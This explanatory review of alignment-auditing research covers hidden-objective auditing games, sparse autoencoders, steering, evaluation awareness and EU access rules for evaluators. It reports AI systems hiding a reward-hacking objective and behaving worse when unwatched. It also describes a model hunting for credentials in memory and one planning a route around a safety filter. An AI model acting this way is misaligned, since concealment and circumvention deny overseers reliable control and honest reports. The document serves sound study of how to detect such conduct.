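AI companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The chatbot learns to give answers that score well. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the chatbot may learn to exploit them instead of giving better answers.

Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models like. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, unnecessary decimal places and reminders to vote. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. They used the other five to test whether the model had learned the general objective or only 47 separate habits. The model also exploited biases it had never been rewarded for exploiting,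 which is why the researchers credit it with an objective.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that secrecy was one of the biases. According to the documents, reward models give very low scores to answers that admit a chatbot's behavior might come from flaws in its training. Avoiding such admissions would therefore help a model get high scores.

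### What the teams could see

None of the teams knew how Anthropic had trained the model. They had to investigate it and write a report, which the researchers who had trained it graded on whether it uncovered the objective. The access they had looks like this:

| | With training data | Without training data |
|---|---|---|
| With internals | Three teams, all successful | No team |
| Without internals | No team | One team, unsuccessful |

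No team had only the model's internals or only the training data, so nobody can tell from the game whether the fourth team, which had neither, needed the internals, the data or both.

Accounts of the result explain the teams' success differently. CeSIA's textbook stresses the training data. *Comparing access-based approaches to detecting AI misalignment*, a note published online, concludes that success depends heavily on "the level of access to model internals". The note counts training data as part of white-box access, so it is correct by its own definition that the white-box teams won, but its conclusion about internals doesn't follow. Casper and colleagues would class the training data as outside-the-box access. A regulator who read only the note might demand a model's weights when the training data would have been more useful.

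The game was also very small, with only four teams. If they were equally good, access made no difference, and exactly one was going to lose, the team with the least access would still have a one in four chance of losing.

### Sparse autoencoders

One winning method used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on another model's activations. It turns each list of activations *h* into a longer list of feature strengths *f*, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild *h* by adding up one direction *d* for each feature:

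f = ReLU(Wh + b), ĥ = Σ fⱼdⱼ + c

Here ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and training sets *W*, *b*, *c* and the directions. It does this by minimizing the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fⱼ

Suppose *h* is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild *h* exactly with strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two directions, or with a strength of 5 on the third alone. The second option has a lower penalty because its total strength is 5 instead of 7. If (0.6, 0.8) is the direction for a concept like "chocolate", the autoencoder has found that concept without labels. Researchers usually work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts on which it is most active.

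According to CeSIA, one participant won by giving the model a text that described the assistant as an AI "with potentially concerning behaviors" and then looking at which features were active. The training samples that most strongly activated one of these features described the biases of reward models.

This method required the model's activations, but the participant also needed the training samples to see what the feature meant. The autoencoder helped locate documents that explained the model's behavior in plain English. The paper cautions that the prompt's wording resembled those documents, which may have accounted for part of the success. If so, an ordinary search for similar text might have found them too.

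In a second, more impressive example from the paper, the model added chocolate to an omelette recipe, and a simple search of the training data didn't reveal why. Features for reward model biases were active at the time, and the researchers showed that they helped cause the suggestion. This provides partial understanding because it connects a particular output to something inside the model that helped produce it, but it doesn't explain how a request for a recipe activated those features.

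The autoencoder's training data included the invented documents, an advantage that an outside auditor might lack. Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model using Llama 3.3 70B and tried an autoencoder that someone else had trained on the original Llama. Among its 20 most active features, they found one that responded when the model quoted a country's population, recommended a film or exploited other biases. It also responded to chemistry terms. The researchers knew what they were looking for and didn't run a new game, so they were unsure whether an auditor would have recognized the feature's importance.

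### Searching the training data

Auditors with the training data could also search it. A semantic search converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then returns the documents closest in meaning to a query. A separate model can do the conversion, so this method doesn't require access to the internals of the model being audited.

*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) lists this as a weakness of the game. The documents more or less state what is wrong with the model, so an auditor who finds one "immediately understands most of the picture". The researcher Fabien Roger commented on the post that searching the data "obviously helps a ton" with this model.

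In this case the auditor comes to understand the model without using its internals. She can explain that it puts chocolate in omelettes because it learned from certain documents that reward models favor chocolate. She would still need to test the model, since it could have been trained on documents about a bias without acting on it. Her explanation covers where the behavior came from, not the computation behind it, though the origin may be more useful to most readers of an audit report.

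Companies can't count on finding such documents for a real model, whose bad behavior could come from millions of ordinary examples. But training data can help detect deliberate tampering. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that monitoring the training data flagged planted examples in cases where black-box audits missed the resulting behavior.

### Behavioral tests

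The third group of methods used only the model's outputs. Anthropic had trained the model to hide its objective when responding as the assistant, but the model could also write the user's side of a conversation. When auditors had it do this, it sometimes wrote revealing questions about the assistant's behavior. Auditors could also have it complete an unfinished sentence about why "the assistant" behaves strangely.

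Sheshadri and colleagues quote the original paper's success rates of 1.2% for writing the user's turn and 11.4% for completing the sentence. If each attempt is independent, 20 attempts at the second method have about a 91% chance of producing at least one hint. So black-box methods had some chance of revealing the secret. An auditor would still have to notice the hint among the 20 answers, and the service would have to accept formats other than a normal chat. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* counts sampling from an unfinished user turn as black-box but calls it non-standard access.

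In the Llama replication, both methods almost never worked after the final round of training against confessions. The planted objective was essentially the same, so small differences in how researchers train such a model can determine whether black-box methods look useful.

One objection to the usual retelling is that behavioral methods may have just needed more work. Building a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of preparation, so a fair comparison would put similar effort into the alternatives. *AuditBench* later showed how much that effort can matter. An AI agent identified planted behaviors in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. Giving the agent a tool that made the target model continue raw text, with no chat format, didn't help (about 35%), partly because the agent never used the tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Success rose to 58.0%, with the same access to the target,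 when another model generated many varied openings and ran them all automatically.

### Later experiments on tools and access

Human auditors can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) avoids this problem by having AI agents play the same game many times. A single agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and it often lost because it fixated on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the win rate to 42%.

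The researchers could then add or remove individual tools. Interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were key to winning. This is better evidence that both helped than the human game gave, because the agent and the target stayed the same while the tools changed. However, Anthropic used this one game both to develop the agents and to test them. The agents also had weaknesses that people don't, such as losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that compensates for those weaknesses might do little for a careful human.

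Other experiments have been less favorable to tools that use internals. *AuditBench* covers 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behavior, and none of the tools it compares searches the training data. Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall, with some exceptions. In one version of a model with planted skepticism of AI regulation, an auditing agent found the behavior in one of 16 runs by chatting, in eight with an autoencoder, and in 15 with either of two automated black-box tools. Steering models toward honesty reduced the agent's overall success from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because it produced false confessions that misled the agent.

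*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* found something similar with models trained to hide a word, an instruction or the user's gender. The best black-box methods, such as writing the first words of the model's reply ("My secret is:") and letting it continue, uncovered the instruction and the gender over 90% of the time. Methods that read activations helped less. They had looked better in an earlier draft because the researchers had trained two sets of models on little besides the secret, which left unnaturally clear traces in the activations. Adding unrelated conversations to the training data removed much of the activation methods' advantage for the hidden word.

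That correction is a reason for caution about every experiment with planted behavior, including the 2025 game, and black-box results have a similar problem. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model organism, meaning a model with a planted flaw, mentioned its planted bias and how often black-box audits succeeded. A researcher could therefore unintentionally favor white-box or black-box methods by how she builds the target model.

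Whether the model tries to hide also matters a great deal. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to conceal it. A human auditor classified all five correctly within two hours by reading conversations that an automated agent had produced, without using the models' internals or training data. The agent's own summary caught only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence got lost among thousands of conversations.

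The two innocent models make this test harder in one respect than the hidden-objective game, where the only model did have a hidden objective, so auditors could not raise a false alarm by suspecting it. In Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game, the auditors accused all three innocent models in the first phase. In the second phase, when they were allowed to train the models, their score rose from one correct answer to two. But the same people played both phases and had 80 more person-hours in the second, so practice and extra time could explain some of the small improvement.

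None of these scores directly measures understanding. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Would This Change Your Answer?* by asking AI agents to predict the effect of changing a prompt. In one case, a model made a coding error that seemed to come from misleading parameter names, and an agent had to judge whether renaming the parameters would prevent it. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use a tool that reads the model's activations, such as a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder. No tool improved the predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant prompt feature and the behavior, but almost never linked them as cause and effect.

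Most of the behaviors were simple, and Karvonen and colleagues still think such tools can provide evidence about a model's internal states that no other method can. But their result is a good reason to distinguish using a model's internals from understanding them.

### How to separate the factors

A better experiment would fill all four boxes of the table by randomly assigning many similar auditors to get the internals, the training data, both or neither, with the same time limit and equally well-developed tools. Suppose 10% of auditors succeed with neither, 20% with internals alone, 50% with data alone and 80% with both. Comparing only the first and last groups, as the 2025 game did, would attribute a gain of 70 percentage points to "white-box access". But internals alone add only 10 points, and data alone adds 40. The other 20 come from having both, which is plausible when auditors need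 training samples to interpret features.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) uses part of this design. Its auditor, GPT-6 Astra, examined medical prediction models by sending them queries, and in a secondary condition it also had the weights of two neural networks. Comparing the same auditor with and without weights isolates their effect much better than comparing different teams does. But the researchers hadn't planted a flaw in either network, so this condition can't show whether weights help an auditor find one.

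Testing whether internals help would require giving all auditors the same access, but with real readings for some and irrelevant ones for others. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* includes a similar comparison. Readings from the original model, which had never learned the secret, mostly didn't help the auditor and sometimes misled it. If a tool helps only when its readings come from the right model, it must be providing real information, not just prompting the auditor to think harder.

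A test of understanding would have to come after the auditors had submitted their answers. They would predict what the model does when someone edits a prompt or suppresses a feature, including in situations they hadn't investigated. An auditor who had found one of Anthropic's documents could probably predict that the model would put chocolate in a soup recipe, but she might have no idea what would happen if someone suppressed the feature that was active when the model wrote the omelette recipe.

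## Two 2026 evaluations that steer or read activations

In the auditing games, researchers planted flaws in the models. In 2026, two groups used activations to evaluate models without planted flaws, and both call their work white-box. Researchers at the University of Virginia steered open models to test whether gender and race affect the models' decisions. Anthropic steered Claude to test whether it behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test, and read its activations for suspicions that didn't appear in its output.

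### Changing an applicant's gender inside the model

To test whether a language model treats loan applicants differently by gender, a bank can give it the same profile twice, once with the word "female" and once with "male", and compare the answers. But the model might ignore that word and still respond to other signs of gender, such as a first name. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Hannah Cyberey, Yangfeng Ji and David Evans leave gender out of the profile and use steering vectors to vary it in the model's activations.

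They first find a steering vector *v* for gender, using a weighted version of the mean difference on sentences that reflect common gender stereotypes. Then, at one layer, they remove whatever gender signal a profile's activations *h* already carry and add a chosen amount λ:

h′ = h − ρu + λv, where ρ = (h − n) · u

Here *u* is *v* scaled to length 1, and *n* is the average activation for neutral sentences. Suppose *v* is (3, 4), so *u* is (0.6, 0.8), and suppose *n* is (1, 1) and *h* is (3, 2). Then ρ is 2, and removing the signal moves the activations to (1.8, 0.4). Setting λ to 1 moves them to (4.8, 4.4), the feminine end, and setting it to −1 moves them to (−1.2, −3.6), the masculine end.

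The researchers repeat this for 11 values of λ between −1 and 1 and fit a straight line to the model's answers. The slope is the model's sensitivity to gender. For example, if the predicted chance of bad credit falls steadily from 40% at λ = −1 to 30% at λ = 1, the slope is −5 percentage points per unit of λ. A bank that wants gender to make no difference would check that the slope is within some chosen distance of zero.

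Cyberey and colleagues tried this on four simulated tasks. In the first, a model read 1,000 profiles from a German dataset and judged each applicant a good or bad credit risk. In the second, it decided whether to convict a defendant and whether to impose the death penalty, given only something the defendant had said in either African American or mainstream white English. The other two tasks were university admissions and medical exam questions. The researchers tested three general models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B) and three models specialized in law, finance or medicine.

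For admissions and medicine, most models showed differences of less than one percentage point between groups on the black-box tests, and the steering results were similarly small. This agreement is reassuring, since a method that found bias everywhere would not be informative. On credit, the two methods disagreed about the size of the bias for Llama and its direction for the finance model. Stating the applicant's gender changed Llama's predictions by 0.69 points in favor of women, while the steering slope was 5.11 points in the same direction. For the finance model, stating the gender suggested a bias of 1.10 points against women, while steering suggested 3.66 points in their favor.

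To find out which method was more accurate, the researchers added first names to the profiles and left out any mention of gender. When they used only names given almost entirely to girls or to boys, Llama's gap grew to 4.26 points. The finance model's gap was 1.84 points in favor of women, now in the same direction as the steering result. This is good evidence that steering had found a real bias. But the name test doesn't require access to activations, so an auditor with black-box access could have found most of Llama's bias by choosing better inputs.

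The conviction results are harder to interpret. The table shows the estimated effect on the conviction rate in percentage points, where a positive number means more convictions for Black defendants. The two steering vectors come from different sets of texts.

| Model | Dialect changed in the prompt | Race stated in the prompt | Steering, first vector | Steering, second vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
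| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B (law) | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

The researchers emphasize that the two steering vectors always agree on the direction of the bias, while the black-box results vary widely. This agreement favors steering, but both vectors could still be wrong, and there was no name test here to settle the question. In all four models, stating that a defendant is Black reduced convictions, and anyone deciding whether to use such a model would want to know why. The legal model's 19.66 also fell to 4.62 with the second vector, perhaps because that vector came from a different layer and had a different scale.

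The sizes aren't directly comparable either. A black-box score is the difference between two groups, while a slope is the change per unit of λ, which is half the distance from −1 to 1. The researchers set the scale using example sentences, which they acknowledge may not represent the inputs in a real audit. So a slope of 5 doesn't mean that female applicants will get a result 5 points better than male applicants.

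A separate check suggests steering had little effect on the rest of the credit decision. The researchers estimated the share of the variation in predictions that came from each of the other variables, such as credit history. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while inserting names changed them by up to 0.07.

Cyberey and colleagues write that white-box access, in the 2024 audit paper's sense, allows "a better understanding of the model's internal mechanisms". Their own results provide only a little of that understanding. They show that moving the activations in a certain direction changes the decision. Since the gender vector comes from stereotyped sentences, it may also carry traits such as caution. If it does, a model that favors cautious applicants and a model that favors women could have the same slope, although a bank would need to fix them differently. Cyberey and colleagues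 acknowledge that their method lets them "partially interpret model decisions" but doesn't fully explain which phrases or patterns in the input drive the changes.

### A model that refuses until someone nudges it

Steering can also show how close a model is to misbehaving. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) built models that refuse harmful requests in ordinary use but comply when someone adds a small, fixed vector to one middle layer. They wanted to prove that a model can pass tests that only observe it and still be easy to push into causing harm, which they call an "audit gap".

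They trained a harmful version of each of three small open models. For the direction of the nudge, they used the difference between the harmful and original versions' average activations, and they set its size at 6% of the activations' usual size. They then trained a third version of each model to prefer refusing when the nudge was absent and complying when it was present. In both cases, the training penalized the model unless the preferred answer's average log-probability per token was at least 0.5 higher than the other's, so a typical token of the preferred answer had to be about 1.65 times as probable as one in the other answer.

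In the table, each cell gives the original model's result first and the altered model's second.

| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with direct harmful requests | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 13% / 5% |
| Probe's average gap between unsafe and safe answers | 0.995 / 0.994 | 0.997 / 0.995 | 0.989 / 0.988 |
| Complies when steered with the 6% nudge | 0% / 96% | 8% / 83% | 17% / 88% |
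| Complies after a push found by optimization | 3% / 54% | 9% / 86% | 48% / 82% |
| Harmful fine-tuning steps needed for 80% compliance | 10 / 5 | 16.7 / 5 | 25 / 5 |

The steering result is unsurprising, because the researchers trained the models to respond to that vector. The optimized push is better evidence, because it was no larger than the nudge and the search program had no access to the nudge's direction. Random pushes of the same size produced compliance at most 12% of the time.

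Jiang and colleagues also measure how much safety a model loses for the size of the push δ:

vulnerability = (drop in harmlessness score) / (log(1 + ‖δ‖) + 0.0001)

If the harmlessness score drops by 2, a push of length 1.72 gives a vulnerability of about 2, and a push of length 6.39 gives about 1. At the layer with the nudge, the altered models scored 2.5 to 3.1 times as high as the originals.

The probe in the second row meets the criterion of using internals because it reads activations, but it missed the problem. It averaged the activations over the model's answer, which was an ordinary refusal. The altered models differed at the last token of the prompt, before the answer began. A probe reading activations at that token might have detected the altered models, but the researchers could calculate the relevant direction only because they had trained a harmful version for comparison.

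They conclude that a safety audit "must intervene on the model, not only observe it". This may be too strong if it means intervening on activations. An automated search for prompts, run only on Llama, got the altered model to comply with 13 of 25 harmful requests and the original with 4. The search used gradients, but the prompts it found were ordinary text. An auditor would also need something to compare a model with. Qwen's 82% compliance rate after a push, for example, is harder to interpret without the original's rate of 48%.

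Nobody knows how common such models are outside the laboratory. The researchers tested four released models with safety training, and only Qwen2.5-7B responded significantly more to the harmful direction than to a random one, complying with 16 of 60 requests instead of 8. The gap matters most for models with public weights, because people who can only chat with a model can't add anything to its activations. A company might still want to know how fragile its model's safety training is.

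### Steering Claude away from suspecting a test

A model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would in real use. Evaluators call this recognition "evaluation awareness." Anthropic investigated it in the system card (the report on a model's safety tests) for Claude Opus 4.6, and again two months later for Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview describes how researchers made three vectors from pairs of prompts. The first contrasted an agent that recognizes a test with one that doesn't, the second contrasted monitored and unmonitored outputs, and the third contrasted an agent that behaves differently when watched with one that doesn't. They subtracted each vector from the activations at every layer while an automated auditor put the model through scenarios designed to provoke bad behavior. They set the steering strength to about a tenth of the average activation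 size in the middle layer, roughly the most they could use before the outputs became strange. For comparison, they also steered with vectors made from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it behaved somewhat worse. The largest change was in helping users with harmful requests. Deception scores rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10. The steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. These experiments used an early version of Mythos Preview, so the numbers may not hold for the version Anthropic released.

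Anthropic had found a similar result with Opus 4.6. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes its finding of "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. Anthropic suggested that the model might be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Alternatively, wondering whether a request is a test might be part of how the model recognizes misuse, and it would wonder this in real use too.

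These interpretations have different practical consequences. Suppose a stranger asks Claude to help buy enriched uranium. "This looks like a test" and "this looks like a trick" could be nearly the same thought, and a vector that suppresses one might suppress the other. In that case, the steered model would be less suspicious than the model customers use, and the test would exaggerate the risk. thezvi says this shouldn't be very hard to check. One could apply the same steering to harmful requests that the model shows no sign of taking for tests. If the model still became more compliant, the vector would be doing more than removing a belief about being tested.

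Evaluators can also edit the model's written reasoning. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports an experiment that did this with OpenAI's o3. Removing thoughts about being evaluated raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such thoughts lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. This method doesn't require access to activations, but the evaluator must be able to edit the reasoning text before the model continues, which ordinary customers can't do. It also misses any suspicion of being evaluated that the model doesn't write down.

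Another experiment in the Mythos Preview card shows why a feature's label is a poor guide to its effect. An early version of the model, asked to submit a code change without the necessary credentials, tried to extract them from the computer's memory. As it did so, a feature that Anthropic had labeled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Suppressing and strengthening the feature both made the model less likely to hunt for credentials. When the feature was suppressed, the model continued the task by ordinary means, but when it was strengthened, the model stopped and refused, saying that the task was unsafe. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky action and the idea that it is bad. Someone who had only tried suppressing the feature could easily have concluded that it simply causes bad behavior.

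### How often Claude suspected a test without mentioning it

Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need access to activations too. As evidence, it cites rates from the Mythos Preview card of 6.5% for unstated evaluation awareness and 0.8% for stated awareness, but it doesn't say what these are percentages of.

The card's main unit is the turn, meaning one response by the model. Anthropic first removed conversations in which the scenario mentioned testing or monitoring. It then took the activations just before each response, used a tool called an activation verbalizer to describe them in words, and had a language model check the descriptions for signs such as "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation". Another check looked for similar statements in the response. Neither check found awareness of being tested in 83.0% of turns, 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed awareness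 in some form, mostly not stated in the response.

Apollo's two figures add up to 7.3%, which fits this total if the remaining 0.3 points are turns in which the awareness was both stated and detected in the activations. So the figures are best read as shares of the turns in one filtered set of tests, and they don't mean that Claude secretly suspected 6.5% of tests.

Counting whole conversations instead of single turns gives a much higher figure. According to Anthropic, 71.3% of conversation branches (separate conversations as the model saw them) showed no unstated awareness, so 28.7% showed some. This is probably the source of the "~29% of transcripts" in *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary. The 28.7% is compatible with the 6.5% figure for single turns, because if every turn had an independent 6.5% chance of showing unstated awareness, about 29% of five-turn conversations would contain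 at least one that did. Most full investigations, which can include many conversations, also showed some unstated awareness, partly because some ended with an open discussion of the evaluation.

For comparison, Anthropic checked 465 conversations from its employees' use of Claude for programming. Only seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%, showed unstated awareness. This suggests the tool doesn't flag awareness at random, but ordinary programming is much less dramatic than the tests. Anthropic acknowledges that false positives could be more common in real situations with higher stakes.

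The choice of tool may matter as much as the unit. Anthropic also built a probe for evaluation awareness from contrasting prompts, and found that its results were noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's. The card presents four conversations that both tools flagged. In one, the model politely refused to help buy uranium, while the verbalizer's output described a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". These cases are more convincing because both tools flagged them, but readers still can't tell which tool to trust on the other conversations.

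Even a correct count wouldn't show that the suspicion changed what the model did. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between the scenarios that aroused the most suspicion and the others. The steering experiments address this question more directly, but they used an earlier version of the model and slightly different scenarios.

### Turning activations into text

The activation verbalizer is the half of a natural language autoencoder that writes the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the full method a month after the Mythos Preview card. They judge the tool by how well its other half, the reconstructor, recovers the original activation *h* from a description. If the reconstructor produces ĥ, the error is ‖h − ĥ‖², and the score is the fraction of variance explained:

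FVE = 1 − (average error of ĥ) / (average error when always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the pair's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A pair of models trained only for a good score could invent a private code, and in early experiments some runs did degenerate into garbled text while their scores improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to read a passage and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it. They admit that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness". The descriptions sound like thoughts partly because the verbalizer learned from another model's guesses about thoughts, so their plausibility isn't evidence that they are accurate.

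To check for a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well as before, which suggests that the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Checking whether the descriptions were true was harder. Where the researchers knew what an activation should contain, the descriptions generally became more informative with training, though sometimes only slightly. For example, accuracy on one set of classification questions rose from 83% to 86%. The descriptions also contained many false statements about the text the model had just read, and training didn't reduce them. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the verbalizer named a source that the passage didn't mention. Statements were more reliable when they described general themes rather than details, or when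 they recurred over several tokens. The researchers therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes.

They also tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. In one experiment, they asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. The researchers edited the verbalizer's description to say that even numbers were penalized, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the outputs. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and steering with a random vector had less effect. This is impressive because the edited description didn't specify which number to choose. But the original behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and it didn't seem to occur through Anthropic's public service.

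Nobody can directly check whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect that belief. They compared tests with real use, steered the model toward and away from the idea of a test, and rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. The descriptions mostly changed as expected in all three cases, though some of the differences for realistic prompts were too small to be sure of. Evaluation awareness appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned it.

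These percentages aren't comparable with those in the Mythos Preview card. Here the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned a test. With this rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token would flag about 5% of transcripts. The rule can also miss awareness, since on a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, it found less awareness than the model openly stated. The researchers recommend using the results only to compare evaluations or conditions. Apollo Research cites a 16% rate from this tool without naming the test, which makes the figure hard to interpret.

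### Is a good description an explanation?

Suppose the verbalizer reads an activation from the Dallas question and writes "thinking about Texas, about to name its capital". This description may not explain why the model answered "Austin". The verbalizer is itself a language model, so it could have supplied "Texas" even if the activation contained only "Dallas" and "capital". And even if the activation did contain "Texas", the model might not have used it to produce the answer.

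Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make much the same objection to their own tool. They call the verbalizer "fundamentally a black box, non-mechanistic method" and write that it can't show which algorithms a model implements. It's also impossible to tell which part of an activation led to a given description. A linear probe is less expressive, but it can't produce a made-up explanation. The verbalizer may also miss information that the model can't put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behavior.

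The researchers reply that the descriptions are useful and that other methods can confirm them. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker writing in English. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, which they could check without the descriptions. They found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

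In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that instead of the calculator. To test this explanation, the researchers traced which features influenced the final answer. They found that one for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92", which supported it.

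The tool also did well on the 2025 auditing game. AI agents that could only chat with the model and read its verbalized activations sometimes discovered that it was exploiting reward models. This weakens the earlier impression that internals helped only by pointing auditors to the right documents. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text didn't help the agents. However, agents that could search just the first stage of the training data did well without the verbalizer, and adding it didn't improve their results. The output of a verbalizer trained on a later layer also never mentioned reward models, so an auditor who chose the wrong layer might have missed the objective.

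The reply justifies using the tool to generate ideas. It gives weaker support for trusting any single description, because a handful of successful cases can't show how often the tool misleads investigators. Most of the accuracy checks also concern statements about the text the model read. Statements about what the model "thinks" are harder to check and matter most in a safety report.

### How the reports word their claims

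The reports differ in how much their wording implies about understanding:

| Source | Wording | Evidence behind it | Could it pass for understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberey and colleagues | "substantial dependence on protected attributes in model predictions" | Predictions change when activations move along a gender or race direction | Partly, since it names a cause |
| Jiang and colleagues | "how easily safety behavior can be destabilized" | Models comply after small pushes or brief fine-tuning | No |
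| Anthropic on Mythos Preview | "white-box methods suggest the model thinks it's in an evaluation" | Generated descriptions of activations refer to tests | Yes, despite "suggest" |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | "NLAs can identify unverbalized evaluation awareness" | Descriptions mention tests more often when a test is more obvious | Yes |
| Anthropic on Mythos 5 | "it is aware that these actions are transgressive" | Interpretability analyses of reckless or destructive actions | Yes, more than the others |

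Jiang and colleagues are the clearest about what they mean by "white-box". They use the term because their audit needs access to the model's internals, and write that they aren't trying to interpret specific circuits.

The word "explanations" in the autoencoder paper's title is easy to misread. The paper defines an explanation of an activation as a text from which someone can approximately recover that activation. A text can meet this definition without giving a reason for anything the model does. A reader who sees that Anthropic used "explanations" of Claude's activations before releasing the model could assume that Anthropic knew why Claude behaved as it did.

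"Aware" is the most misleading word, because it can mean either that the model registered a rule or that it thought breaking the rule was wrong. In one incident, a safety filter stopped an early version of Mythos Preview from adding a dangerous setting to a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, then planned to let the user add the setting when starting the script. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active as it wrote the plan, but the verbalizer described the model as considering the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features showed that the model was getting around a check, "but not that it thinks circumvention is wrong". The sentence about Mythos 5, in the summary of that model's alignment tests, doesn't make this distinction. Someone who read only the summary could conclude that Anthropic had found the model knowingly doing wrong, when the activations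 may have shown only that it had registered a rule.

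## Access levels for outside evaluators in European rules and 2026 proposals

Because Anthropic owned Claude Mythos Preview, it could steer the model away from treating a situation as a test. An outside evaluator would have to ask for access to repeat the experiment. That access depends mostly on voluntary agreements and, in Europe, on a code of practice that leaves much of the decision to the company.

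### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most advanced general-purpose models for systemic risks, such as helping someone make biological weapons. Companies can meet this requirement by following a code that independent experts wrote. The code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and companies can show compliance in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can take enforcement action, such as requesting access to a model, from August 2, 2026.

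Appendix 3.4 of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies to give evaluation teams "adequate access" to the model. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that the chapter's obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The appendix lists activations, gradients, logits (the scores from which a model computes its output probabilities), chains of thought and other technical details. It also lists the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations, such as one without training to refuse requests. Evaluators should also get information, including the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results, and enough computing power and staff. Under the appendix, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

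Appendix 3.5 extends all of this to independent outside evaluators. Companies must use them unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or unless they search early and can't find anyone qualified.

The list of technical access includes the words "as appropriate" and "and/or", so a company doesn't have to provide everything on it. Companies also have to consider the security risks of deeper access. This flexibility is partly sensible, because someone testing whether a model can write computer viruses may learn more from a version that doesn't refuse than from activations. But a company could also decide that activations are never appropriate. An evaluator who disagreed could cite Appendix 3.2, which requires techniques that minimize the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, though she would still have to persuade the company that reading activations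 is one of them.

A separate provision, Measure 3.5, applies once the model is on the market. It gives outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest mitigations, but it doesn't mention activations. An evaluator who measured a model's honesty from its activations before release might therefore be unable to repeat the measurement afterward.

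These provisions concern access to a model's internals rather than understanding of them. The Code lists a lack of explainability as a possible source of systemic risk, but its standards for rigorous evaluations are validity and reproducibility. An evaluator can meet both without explaining why the model produces its outputs.

### Three levels of access

Jacob Charnock and four colleagues, including Stephen Casper of the 2024 audit paper, tried to make "appropriate" more concrete in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They distinguish access to the model, information about it and time allowed for the evaluation, then combine them into three levels, AL1, AL2 and AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

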